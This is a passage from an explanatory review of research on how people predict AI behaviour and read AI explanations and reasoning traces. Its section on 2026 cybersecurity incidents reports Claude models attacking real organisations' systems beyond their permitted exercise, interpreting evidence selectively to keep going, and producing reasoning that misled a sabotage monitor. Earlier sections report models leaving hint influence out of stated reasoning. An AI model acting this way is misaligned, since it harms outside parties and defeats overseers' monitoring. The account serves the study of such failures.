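The size of people's errors also depends on which AI they are predicting. When He and colleagues gave three other models 100 tokens to share, GPT-4o-mini gave away 31, Gemini 1.5 Pro 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash none. Participants' average prediction of 32 almost matched GPT-4o-mini's choice. But Gemini 1.5 Pro was even further from human choices than GPT-4o in eight of the nine problems. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had 200 tokens instead of 100, however, it gave away half. Anyone who assumes that this model has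 a stable trait such as generosity will mispredict it, whether they base that assumption on themselves or on people in general.

### How better alignment can leave a user worse off

He et al. also use their model to work out what happens when people who predict an AI by projecting from themselves delegate decisions to it. Suppose someone has to decide how much to donate to an unfamiliar charity. The right amount varies between charities, with a standard deviation of £10 around the person's usual donation, and the loss from a mistake is the square of the error. If they give the usual amount, the average loss is 10² = 100. Researching the charity would reveal the right amount, but it takes time and effort. Delegating to an AI takes no effort, but the AI always misses the right amount by *b* pounds, for a loss of *b*².

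A user with an *r* of 0.5 thinks the AI misses by half as much as it does. If *b* is £22, they expect a miss of £11 and a loss of 121. Giving the usual amount results in a loss of only 100, so they never delegate. If a better-aligned model misses by £18, the user expects a miss of £9 and a loss of 81, so they delegate whenever the loss from doing research would be greater than that. The true loss from delegating is 18² = 324, so they are worse off than with the less aligned model, which they didn't use.

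The improvement itself benefits anyone who already delegated to the old model. The harm comes when a user starts to delegate too early, while the AI is still worse than their usual donation. With an *r* of 0.5, this happens when the AI misses by between £10 and £20. With an *r* of 0.2, which is at the high end of the experiment's estimates, it happens when the AI misses by between £10 and £50.

Self-projection can also lead people to delegate too much. Suppose the AI always picks the right amount for an average donor, but the user would like to give £16 more. With a ρ of 0.4, they expect the AI to fall short by only £9.60, a squared loss of about 92, so they sometimes delegate. The true loss is 256. A user who would like to give £17 more expects a loss of about 104 and never delegates. The second user ends up better off, even though the AI suits them less.

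No one in the experiment delegated anything, so these results depend on the model's assumptions, such as a loss that grows with the square of the error. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), which is closer to practice, participants helped create AI agents to represent their preferences about household energy, and most came to feel that their agents represented them well. Independent checks found a mixed match, which was best on questions where people agreed with one another and worst where they differed, as one would expect from agents that resemble the average person more than the individual. But participants sometimes preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their views to fit it. People may therefore feel that an AI resembles them because it has influenced them, rather than because they have projected onto it.

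### Assuming that hard questions are hard for everyone

People also have to predict whether a model will get a factual question right. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that they do this by projecting their sense of what is hard:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

Here λ is the degree of projection. In August 2023, the researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from TIMSS, an international school test. They measured difficulty for people by the share of adults who got each question wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for people, but it failed about a fifth of the time regardless of how hard people found the question.

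Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly. The average estimate fell from about 90% for the easiest questions to 65% for the hardest. People overestimated ChatGPT on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones. Another 222 people estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had answered correctly, and their average estimate fell from about 85% to 30%.

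The drop was about half as steep for ChatGPT. People may have projected only partly, but they may instead have pictured ChatGPT as a very good pupil, whose results would fall less as questions got harder. Participants thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than people are, and the most optimistic tenth of those who made estimates for a person gave almost the same pattern of answers as those judging ChatGPT. Participants also had to solve each question before they judged it, which must have made its difficulty hard to ignore.

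Difficulty affects what people conclude from a single answer too. Suppose someone thinks a pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. A strong pupil answers 99% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones correctly, while a weak pupil answers 85% and 20%. If the pupil fails an easy question, the probability that they are strong drops to 6%, but if they fail a hard one, it drops only to 20%. A correct answer to a hard question raises it to 80%, while a correct answer to an easy one raises it only to 54%.

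This reasoning works well for pupils, but it misleads people about a system that fails easy and hard questions equally often. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people apply it to ChatGPT anyway. Participants raised their expectations more after seeing ChatGPT solve a hard question than after seeing it solve an easy one, and lowered them more after seeing it fail an easy question than a hard one. The question's difficulty made less difference after failures than after successes.

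### From one answer to the next

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalise across a much wider range of subjects. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

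For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict many of them from the text of the questions. BERT's predictions suggest that wrong answers change people's minds more often than right ones. They also fit the idea that people project difficulty. People probably won't change their view of how a model would do on a complex chemistry question if it answers a simple question about colours correctly, but they are more likely to if it gets the simple one wrong.

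Vafa and colleagues argue that a more capable model can serve its users worse than a less capable one. For example, a model might be able to do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who has seen it solve a few problems may trust it with all of mathematics. They could then get a higher share of wrong answers than from a model that can do only arithmetic, which they would use only for arithmetic. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that the benefits of an AI depend on both its average quality and whether users can find the areas where it is reliable.

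Vafa and colleagues compared BERT's predictions of people's beliefs with the answers of eight models: Alpaca, Mistral, StripedHyena, three sizes of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They scored each model by how well people's predicted confidence matched its answers. GPT-4 scored best for users who rely on a model whenever they think it is more than 50% likely to be right. For users who need to be 99% sure because mistakes have serious consequences, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca scored best, at 0.392.

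The high-stakes scores do not show that someone who switched from Alpaca to GPT-4 would get more wrong answers. At the 99% threshold, a model's score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be about the questions it gets wrong. The published scores imply an average confidence of a little over 60% on those questions for every model, including GPT-4. People do seem to be overconfident about all these models, but the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is tiny and comes from a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The researchers also adjusted the scores in a way that gives GPT-4 no credit for making fewer mistakes.

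### Making an AI seem less human

If people project because an AI seems human, a less human presentation should reduce projection. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of mathematics questions. People got 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set right, while the AI got 66% of each right. Participants practised on 60 questions, giving each to a person or the AI and seeing the result. They then chose who should answer ten more questions from each set. The best plan was to give the easy ones to a person and the hard ones to the AI.

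For 59 participants, the AI was called "Morgan", had a human-like logo, and gave answers that appeared as if being typed. For another 58, it was a "black box", described in the instructions in impersonal language. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI all the questions, compared with 15% in the black box group. The share who chose the best plan was 55% in the Morgan group and 73% in the black box group.

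An earlier run with about 150 people in each group also found that fewer people handed everything to the black box, but it did not find that more people chose the best plan. The evidence that people's choices improved therefore comes from one small sample, the later run. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that many participants in the earlier run had misjudged which set was harder for people, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" in the later one. The black box also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, but this did not explain why fewer of them gave it everything.

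The name "black box" may also have suggested to participants that they did not know how the system worked, which is different from suggesting that it was not a person. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that the way language models are presented changes which mental capacities people attribute to them.

In this experiment, giving the AI all of the final 20 questions would produce about 13.2 correct answers on average, not far below the 14.4 from the best plan, while relying on people throughout would produce 10.1. Even so, after 60 practice questions, a third of those who used Morgan still could not tell its strengths from its weaknesses. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) similarly found that users carry their early impressions of an AI from one task to another.

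### When a mistake looks inhuman

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey compares a parent's question with a library of questions with vetted answers, and shows the answer to the closest match. If it picks the wrong match, the parent gets sound advice about something else. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or on the best brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

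In the experiment, 905 current or expectant parents each read five real exchanges with Dewey, three useful and two useless. Half of them saw useless answers that other parents had rated as fairly reasonable misunderstandings. For the same questions, the rest saw useless answers that seemed less reasonable, and their confidence in Dewey fell 80% more than the first group's. At the end, 39% of them chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the first group. In the next three weeks, 1.3% of them used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the first group, but these were only about 6 and 15 people.

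The researchers conclude that parents projected onto Dewey a human sense of which questions are similar. Dewey's answers were mostly very useful, so a bizarre mistake was a poor guide to its quality. But parents could also have lost confidence through representation inference. Someone who sees Dewey answer a question about car seat brands with advice on baby food brands might conclude that it matches wording rather than topic. That would be a fairly good guess at how Dewey works and a sensible reason to expect more mistakes. The experiment measured trust and use, so it can't separate representation inference from projection.

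In an interview for MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggested that developers could consider people's reactions in training, since some mistakes damage trust much more than others.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. Human difficulty is a better guide to some recent results than it was to ChatGPT's mathematics. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested language models on Dutch word puzzles and found that they generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three human judgments had got wrong. Someone who expected it to struggle where people do would be roughly right about which puzzles it finds harder, but would greatly underestimate how many it can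 solve.

In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models correctly answered 60% of beginner questions in a French trivia game, 52% of intermediate ones and 48% of expert ones. But on the topics where they scored lowest, models did little better than guessing at every level, while five French speakers did gradually worse from beginner to expert. A person who expects a model to handle at least the beginner questions on those topics will overestimate it.

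Newer models do not necessarily choose as people do either. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that when GPT 5.2 simulated people, the preferences it produced were not notably closer to real ones. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that language models imitate average people well but understate how much people differ. Where that holds, someone may predict a model quite well by assuming it will choose as the average person would, but someone with unusual tastes will not predict it well by assuming it shares them.

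He and colleagues expect *r* to change as models change, but think self-projection may last. If two people predict different answers from the same model to the same prompt, at least one of them is wrong, however well aligned the model is.

People's expectations about difficulty may affect their beliefs about an AI more than their behavior. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) compared an AI that made mistakes on hard tasks, as users tend to expect, with one that made them on easy tasks. It suggests that these error patterns can shape people's beliefs about a tool without changing how much they are willing to pay for it.

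### Human-like predictions without a human-like representation

A participant may predict that an AI will give away 32 tokens because they think it weighs its user's interests against a stranger's, as a person would, or because they think it reproduces what people tend to write about sharing. They may also have no idea how it works and start from a familiar number. The prediction is the same in each case, so ρ and *r* show that people's predictions default to human behaviour, but not which representation they attribute to the AI, or whether they attribute one at all.

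The same is true of difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux compare their participants with someone who knows that ChatGPT does best on questions that resemble its training text and therefore ignores how hard people find them. But that person might also expect more failures on hard questions because they suppose such questions are rarer online. A better test would include a famous hard puzzle and a new easy one. Someone who projects human difficulty would expect the AI to fail the famous puzzle, while someone thinking about its training text would think it more likely to fail the new one.

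Most users know very little about how an AI works, and Dreyfuss and Raux argue that it could be entirely rational for them to project from how a person would perform. A user who assumed nothing and learned about each task separately would avoid some mistakes, but might take so long that they missed out on a useful tool. Language models also learn largely from text that people wrote, so some resemblance to people is a reasonable first guess.

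This defence works better for anthropomorphic projection than for self-projection. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained on the writing of millions of people to share one user's appetite for risk. Users can still treat their own choices as evidence of what people do, unless they know their tastes are unusual.

Even the average person's behavior may be the wrong starting point for predicting a language model, because what people write about a choice can differ from what they do. GPT-4o gave away 49% of 100 tokens, 48% of 200 and 48% of 300, while participants gave away about 27% when they made the choice themselves. But many people would probably call an even split fair, so someone who based their prediction on what people say about sharing might have predicted GPT-4o quite well.

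It can also be useful to attribute beliefs to a model without projecting one's own. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single inferred belief predicts the actions of the most capable models well, even in subject areas and under kinds of instruction that the researchers had not used to fit their method. The method worked much less well for weaker models. The researchers estimated each belief from the model's own responses, without assuming that it matched a person's. Their result supports treating a capable model as an agent with beliefs, but a user who assumes the model shares their own beliefs is using a different method.

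## What people infer from explanations and stated reasoning

An AI system can provide an explanation along with its answer. An image classifier may come with a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that most influenced its decision, and a language model may write out its reasoning. These explanations could show people how the system represents a situation, when they would otherwise project their own representation onto it. But people still have to interpret the explanation, and they may project their own representation onto that too.

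### Comparing a saliency map with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose a theory of how people interpret saliency maps. In their theory, people who haven't yet seen a map expect the classifier to choose the label they would choose themselves. They then compare its map with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible label. The better the match for a label, the more strongly they believe the classifier chose that label.

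The theory expresses this with Bayes' rule:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) / Σ_c′ [p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x)]

Here *x* is the picture, *e* is the classifier's map and *c* is a label. P(c | x) is how likely the person thought the label was before seeing the map. The other term, p(e | c, x), measures how well the map fits the label:

p(e | c, x) = λ × exp[−λ × (1 − similarity)]

The similarity is 1 if the classifier's map and the person's own map for that label highlight the same areas in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no area in common. The number λ sets how quickly the fit declines as the maps diverge. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people generalise less from one thing to another as the two become less similar.

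In one of the experiment's trials, the possible labels were "toaster" and "quill". Suppose that such a picture has just two regions, the body of a toaster and a thin pale strip beside it, and that a person gives "toaster" a probability of 0.7. They would mark only the body to justify "toaster" and only the strip to justify "quill". The classifier's map gives the body a weight of 0.28 and the strip a weight of 0.96, which are also its similarities to the person's two maps. If λ is 3, the exponential terms are exp(−3 × 0.72) = 0.115 for "toaster" and exp(−3 × 0.04) = 0.887 for "quill". The probability of "quill" rises from 0.3 to

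0.3 × 0.887 / (0.3 × 0.887 + 0.7 × 0.115) ≈ 0.77

If the classifier answered "quill", the map helped. But the classifier might have used the strip to reach the correct answer, "toaster", perhaps because many toasters in its training photographs stood next to something similar. The person would then see the same map, reach the same 0.77, and be wrong.

According to the theory, people therefore project their own thinking onto the classifier twice. They first expect it to choose the label they would choose. When the map makes them reconsider, they assume that it connects parts of a picture to labels as they do. Still, someone who switches from "toaster" to "quill" has used evidence about this particular classifier, so they are no longer simply assuming that it sees what they see.

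### Testing the theory

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs, 59 of which the network ResNet-50 had misclassified. As in the earlier experiment with the barn and the flagpole, participants predicted whether the network had chosen the correct label or one alternative. The alternative was the network's wrong answer or, if the network had been right, a label it often confused with the correct one. Predictions from 41 participants who saw no maps provided the starting probabilities, and 46 others made predictions with maps. To find out what maps people would draw, the researchers had 65 people outline the part of each picture relevant to the correct label and 72 outline the part relevant to the alternative.

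Without maps, participants predicted that the network would be right 73% of the time, but it labeled only 34% of the pictures correctly. Maps raised fidelity, the share of predictions that matched the network's label, by 14 percentage points when the network was wrong and lowered it by about 3 points when the network was right. The effect varied widely between pictures, and maps made predictions worse for 33 of the 89. The theory's predictions for each picture had a correlation of 0.86 with participants' predictions.

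The 73% result fits projection, but it may instead reflect a belief that AI is accurate. Someone who thinks image classifiers are very accurate will predict the label they believe is correct. The two explanations are hard to separate in this task because people nearly always think their own label is the correct one.

Comparing the maps provides better evidence. The full model predicted people's responses to the maps better than a version that used only the starting probabilities, which would already include any belief in the network's accuracy. The regions that other people had outlined helped to predict which maps changed people's minds, which a general belief in the network's accuracy does not explain.

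Including the maps reduced the average squared error by 0.014, a modest improvement. The correlation of 0.86 is high, but much of it may come from the starting probabilities, because a picture that misleads people without a map will often mislead them with one. The researchers also did not preregister the correlation analysis.

The drawing task complicates the claim that people compare the network's map with their own. Participants outlined the object for the correct label, but for the other label they outlined the regions "you believe the robot attended to". They were therefore guessing how a machine could have made this mistake, and some may have drawn a different map from the one they would use to justify the label themselves.

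### What an explanation leaves out

A saliency map shows which part of a picture affected a classifier's output, but not how the classifier interpreted that part. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue that people tend to fill such gaps themselves. They draw on research into how people explain one another's actions, which suggests that people look for what the agent believed, what caused that belief, and what else affected the outcome.

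In one example, debris on a self-driving car's camera causes it to read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. The car is therefore driving at 50 km/h when it hits a bump, leaves the road and crashes into a wall. The crash would not have happened without the bump, but only the debris affected how the car represented the speed limit.

Suppose the car's owner hears only that it was driving at 50 in a 20 zone when it hit a bump. They may explain the speed by imagining why they would have driven that fast. If they decide that the car ignores speed limits when it is running late, they will expect it to speed on other roads too. Someone who knows that the car misread a sign because its camera was dirty will expect the speeding to stop once the camera is clean.

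Jacovi and colleagues examined many explanation methods and found that each left out at least one of these parts. Text highlighting, for example, may leave much for the reader to guess. The researchers cite Marzouk, who notes that people mark a passage because it contains a definition, is easy to forget, is unclear, or says something they disagree with. When an AI system highlights a word, a reader could assume any of these reasons, and perhaps none applies.

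They consider an explanation successful if it gives people an account of the system that its later behaviour does not contradict. They therefore recommend explanations that include all the parts, along with tools that let people change the situation and see what the system does. They did not measure whether supplying the missing part improves anyone's predictions.

People may not expect a machine to mention its representation. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (Kopecka and Such, 2025), 180 UK residents each saw a picture of one of three household robots, ranging from a one-armed machine to a lifelike android. They wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give for each of ten actions. Most of the 1,800 explanations referred to mental capacities, mainly perception, desire and thinking. Such references were more common for the more human-looking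 robots.

Kopecka and Such counted "The fridge was empty" as a reference to perception, because the robot must have perceived this. But the sentence describes the fridge, and the listener has to assume that the robot was right. If the robot's camera had missed a carton at the back, "I detected no food" would be a more useful explanation. The study shows which explanations people expect, which may not be the ones that would help them predict a robot.

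### Does stated reasoning show what drove the answer?

Many language models write a reasoning trace, text that works through a problem before the final answer. The trace can look like a full account of what the model noticed and how it interpreted the question, but users often see something other than the trace itself. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) distinguishes the trace from the version a product displays, and treats neither as a reliable record of the model's internal computation.

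Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer. To test this, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

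These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its earlier figure, perhaps because the hints were more explicit. A different method of classifying the same responses raised the overall rate to 82.6%.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, 54% of those citing an expert's opinion, and 36% of those presenting the option as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. A reader would therefore be least likely to learn that social pressure or consistency with an earlier choice had influenced a model's answer.

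Someone who reads only the final answer learns even less. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. But answers are usually short, and no one had asked the models what influenced them, so they may have left out the hint along with most of their reasoning.

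Even when a trace mentions everything relevant, a reader may not be able to tell which parts mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in a model's solutions to mathematics problems. They had the model continue from just before the step and from just after it, 50 times each, and counted how often it reached its original final answer. The importance of step *a* after the text *s* is

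A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V is the share of continuations that reach that answer without the step already in place, and Q is the share with it. In one geometry solution, two similar sentences each said that the model might have made an error. One of them made no difference to the final answer, but the other raised the probability of reaching it from about 52% to 94%.

Language models that read the traces identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but scored far below the best result the measurements would allow. Training a model for the task helped a good deal on solutions with wrong answers and much less on solutions with right ones. All the judges were AI systems, so the results do not show how well people would do, but they suggest that the text contains only part of the information any reader would need to identify the important steps.

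Du and colleagues also found that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, was likely to reach the correct answer from the first step in 61% of its solutions with thinking mode on, compared with 24% with it off. They conclude that thinking helps mainly because the model has effectively solved more problems before it starts writing. However, each continuation from that step included new reasoning, so a high score there shows that the model will probably get the answer right, but not that it could do so without that reasoning.

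Some evidence also favours stated reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation helps predict its answer to a related question, such as a medical case with some details changed. The explanations helped for every model in the study. This is compatible with the results on hints, because an explanation can omit one influence and still reveal others. But another AI model made the predictions, and a person might interpret the same explanations differently.

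### How people read a model's reasoning

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell how the sentences in a reasoning trace depend on one another. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple mathematics problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. Eighty university graduates then answered 50 questions about which of four sentences, if removed, would change the later one.

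In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the sentence that made a difference to it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader might well choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of the sprints, but the model wrote much the same thing without that sentence.

Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. No one scored above 48%, and experience with AI did not help. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct on only about 40% of those questions.

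Participants scored 38% on the traces from DeepSeek-R1 but only 21% on those from Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing. The below-chance score and the participants' frequent agreement suggest that they shared an idea of how reasoning works. An obvious possibility is that they assumed each sentence depends on the earlier one containing the information it uses, as it would in a person's argument. If so, they were projecting human reasoning onto the models, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

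Levy and colleagues conclude that people fundamentally misunderstand reasoning traces, but their test is narrow. The problem gave the length of each sprint, so the model could still find it there after the sentence repeating it was removed. Removing a sentence can also change what a model writes next without changing its solution. Someone who fails this test might still see from a trace that the model misread the question, and use that to predict its answer to a similar one.

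Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people judge answers they can't check. Participants who had finished secondary school saw DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult entrance-exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, half of them wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

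| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Said it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 57% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 64% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 72% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw reasoning traces accepted more correct answers than people who saw no explanation, and the same share of wrong ones. These results do not support the study's conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Showing people an argument for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance with about 100 judgments in each group.

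The last column shows that participants found the arguments for the answer most helpful for understanding how the AI reached it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote those arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had finished. Participants gave the lowest rating to the text that came from DeepSeek-R1's own work on the problem. People's sense that they understand how a model reached an answer is therefore a poor guide to whether they do.

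### Judging what a model took its situation to be

In 2026, Anthropic had to decide how far to trust its models' stated reasoning. In four incidents, Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. They may have mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise, or they may have knowingly attacked a stranger. These are different kinds of error, and the actions alone could fit either.

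Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the incidents in July. The company judged them closer to operational failures because the models regularly referred to the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic changed its verdict in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

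The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Investigators showed separate copies of the model each output it had received from the systems it was using, in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of these outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions.

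Anthropic sees this gap as evidence of bias, but part of it may have another explanation. The copies had to say whether each piece looked real, while no one had asked the original model to do so. The original had also been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to interpret ambiguous signs as simulated.

The investigators also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its most harmful plan, it said they might in up to 88% of its answers. That share later fell to almost zero, even though the evidence that the systems were real kept growing. The evidence alone did not determine its answers, since the model was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when the question described its answer as private (27% against 13%).

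Other tests changed the evidence and let the model continue from there. When the investigators added signs that the systems were real just before the model committed to the plan, the share of replays in which it said they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time in either case. Only an unambiguous statement that a target was on the public internet stopped it from carrying out the plan by its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

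The model's beliefs about its situation therefore explain only part of what it did. The delivery robot stops even when an obstacle is unlikely, because a collision would be so much worse for it than stopping. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%. An agent that gave much weight to avoiding harm to outsiders would have stopped without needing to be nearly certain that the target was real.

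The investigators also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the translation suggested they were real. The tools' output can be made up, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak.

The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth had done similar things for different reasons:

| Model | What it said about its targets | What changed its behaviour in replays |
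|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | An unambiguous statement that a target was real |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Signs that it did not have permission |

To interpret a model's actions, people need to ask whether it thought its target was permitted, as well as whether it knew the target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that the company it targeted was real, and further evidence of this made almost no difference to what it did. But it counted the company as a permitted target because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional one in the exercise and could be reached from the exercise's network. When investigators added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the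 model interacted with the company's systems fell from 69% to 23%. A direct prohibition reduced it to zero.

Anthropic concluded that the models were misaligned in that they interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Anthropic was judging its own models, although it had arranged an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

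Anthropic did not find a single cause but suggests that training may have contributed. Many of its models' training environments are simulated, so a model that is unsure whether its environment is real may lean towards concluding that it is simulated. People who judge from their own experience, in which the internet is always real, would not expect this.

The incident also shows how stated reasoning can mislead an observer. Anthropic checked the Mythos 5 transcript with an AI monitor designed to catch sabotage and very reckless behaviour. With the model's reasoning included, the monitor treated the surroundings as simulated and flagged only about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% when the investigators removed the reasoning.

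## Whether experience with a machine corrects people's picture of it

Regular users of an AI system see many of its answers, and these could correct a mistaken picture of it even if no one explains the system to them. Which mistakes the answers correct depends on what each person infers from them.

Suppose someone shows a program a photograph of a green banana, asks what colour the banana is, and gets the answer "yellow". They could learn only to expect "yellow" the next time they ask about a banana. They could lower their estimate of the program's ability and expect more mistakes about colours. Or they could revise the representation they attribute to it, concluding that it answers from the words of the question and largely ignores the photograph. Only this conclusion would lead them to expect "red" for a green strawberry, or "yellow" for a photograph with no banana in it.

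Experience with a machine doesn't always improve even people's predictions of what it will do. People predicted the robot behind the curtain much better after seeing it answer once, though they may have been using a simple rule. But frequent users of generative AI predicted GPT-4o's economic choices no better than other people did.

### Learning from fifty answers

Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, tested whether people could learn to predict a program that often made the banana mistake. The program, which they called Vicki, was competitive for its time, correctly answering 62% of a standard set of questions about pictures, while people scored 83%. It had to choose from a list of 1,000 answers and could not reject a question, so if someone asked what the people in an empty scene were doing, it named something people might do there.

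Each participant saw the same question, such as "What time is it?", with 100 different photographs. Some predicted whether the program would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. Those who received feedback saw the correct prediction after each of the first 50 photographs. The scores come from the last 50, when no one received feedback.

| | Right or wrong | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
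| Participants without feedback | 63% | 21% |
| Participants with feedback | 76% | 51% |
| Always giving the likeliest response to that question | 58% | 31% |

Only 28 people took part in this comparison, about seven for each combination of task and feedback, but the gain on exact answers is very large. It is also well beyond what people could have achieved by learning only the program's most common answer, which would have scored 31%. Projection can't explain the gain either, because the researchers paired the questions in this task with random photographs, most of which probably didn't fit the questions.

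Participants learned some things about the program's categories. Those who saw the question "What time is it?" found that the program answered with periods such as "daytime" rather than clock times. Others realised that it could not count people in detail and based its numbers on the general look of the scene. This comes close to representation inference, but someone could do as well by remembering which kinds of picture went with which answers.

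Asking about a different object would show whether participants had inferred a general rule or only learned particular answers. A participant who has concluded that the program reports the main colour of the whole picture when asked about an umbrella should expect it to do the same when asked about grass. Someone who has learned only which pictures produce which umbrella colours would have no basis for a prediction.

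In another version, participants trained on groups of 4 to 16 photographs for which the program had given the same answer. This made the common pattern easier to see, and they guessed 69% of the answers correctly during training. But they then correctly predicted only 42% of the answers to single photographs, compared with 51% for people who had trained on single photographs.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also gave some participants explanations along with the feedback. These showed how confident the program was in its top five answers, or marked the parts of the picture it relied on. No type of explanation significantly improved predictions over feedback alone, although with 14 people for each explanation and task, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.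 The program's output did contain enough information for a small neural network, trained on tens of thousands of examples, to predict with 81% accuracy whether the program would be right, using its scores for all 1,000 answers.

Vicki always gave the same answer to the same question and picture, but current chatbots can answer differently each time, and companies replace them often. What a person learns from fifty answers may therefore not stay true for long. Chandrasekaran and colleagues expected people to need to familiarise themselves again after every major update, although in informal tests, what people had learned about one model carried over to another.

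### Expecting an AI's abilities to go together

Feedback can also change how able people think an AI is, which need not involve any view of how it works. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, studied these estimates with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate how good a pupil is from how hard the questions are. It gives each pupil an ability, *a*, and each set of questions a difficulty, *d*. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

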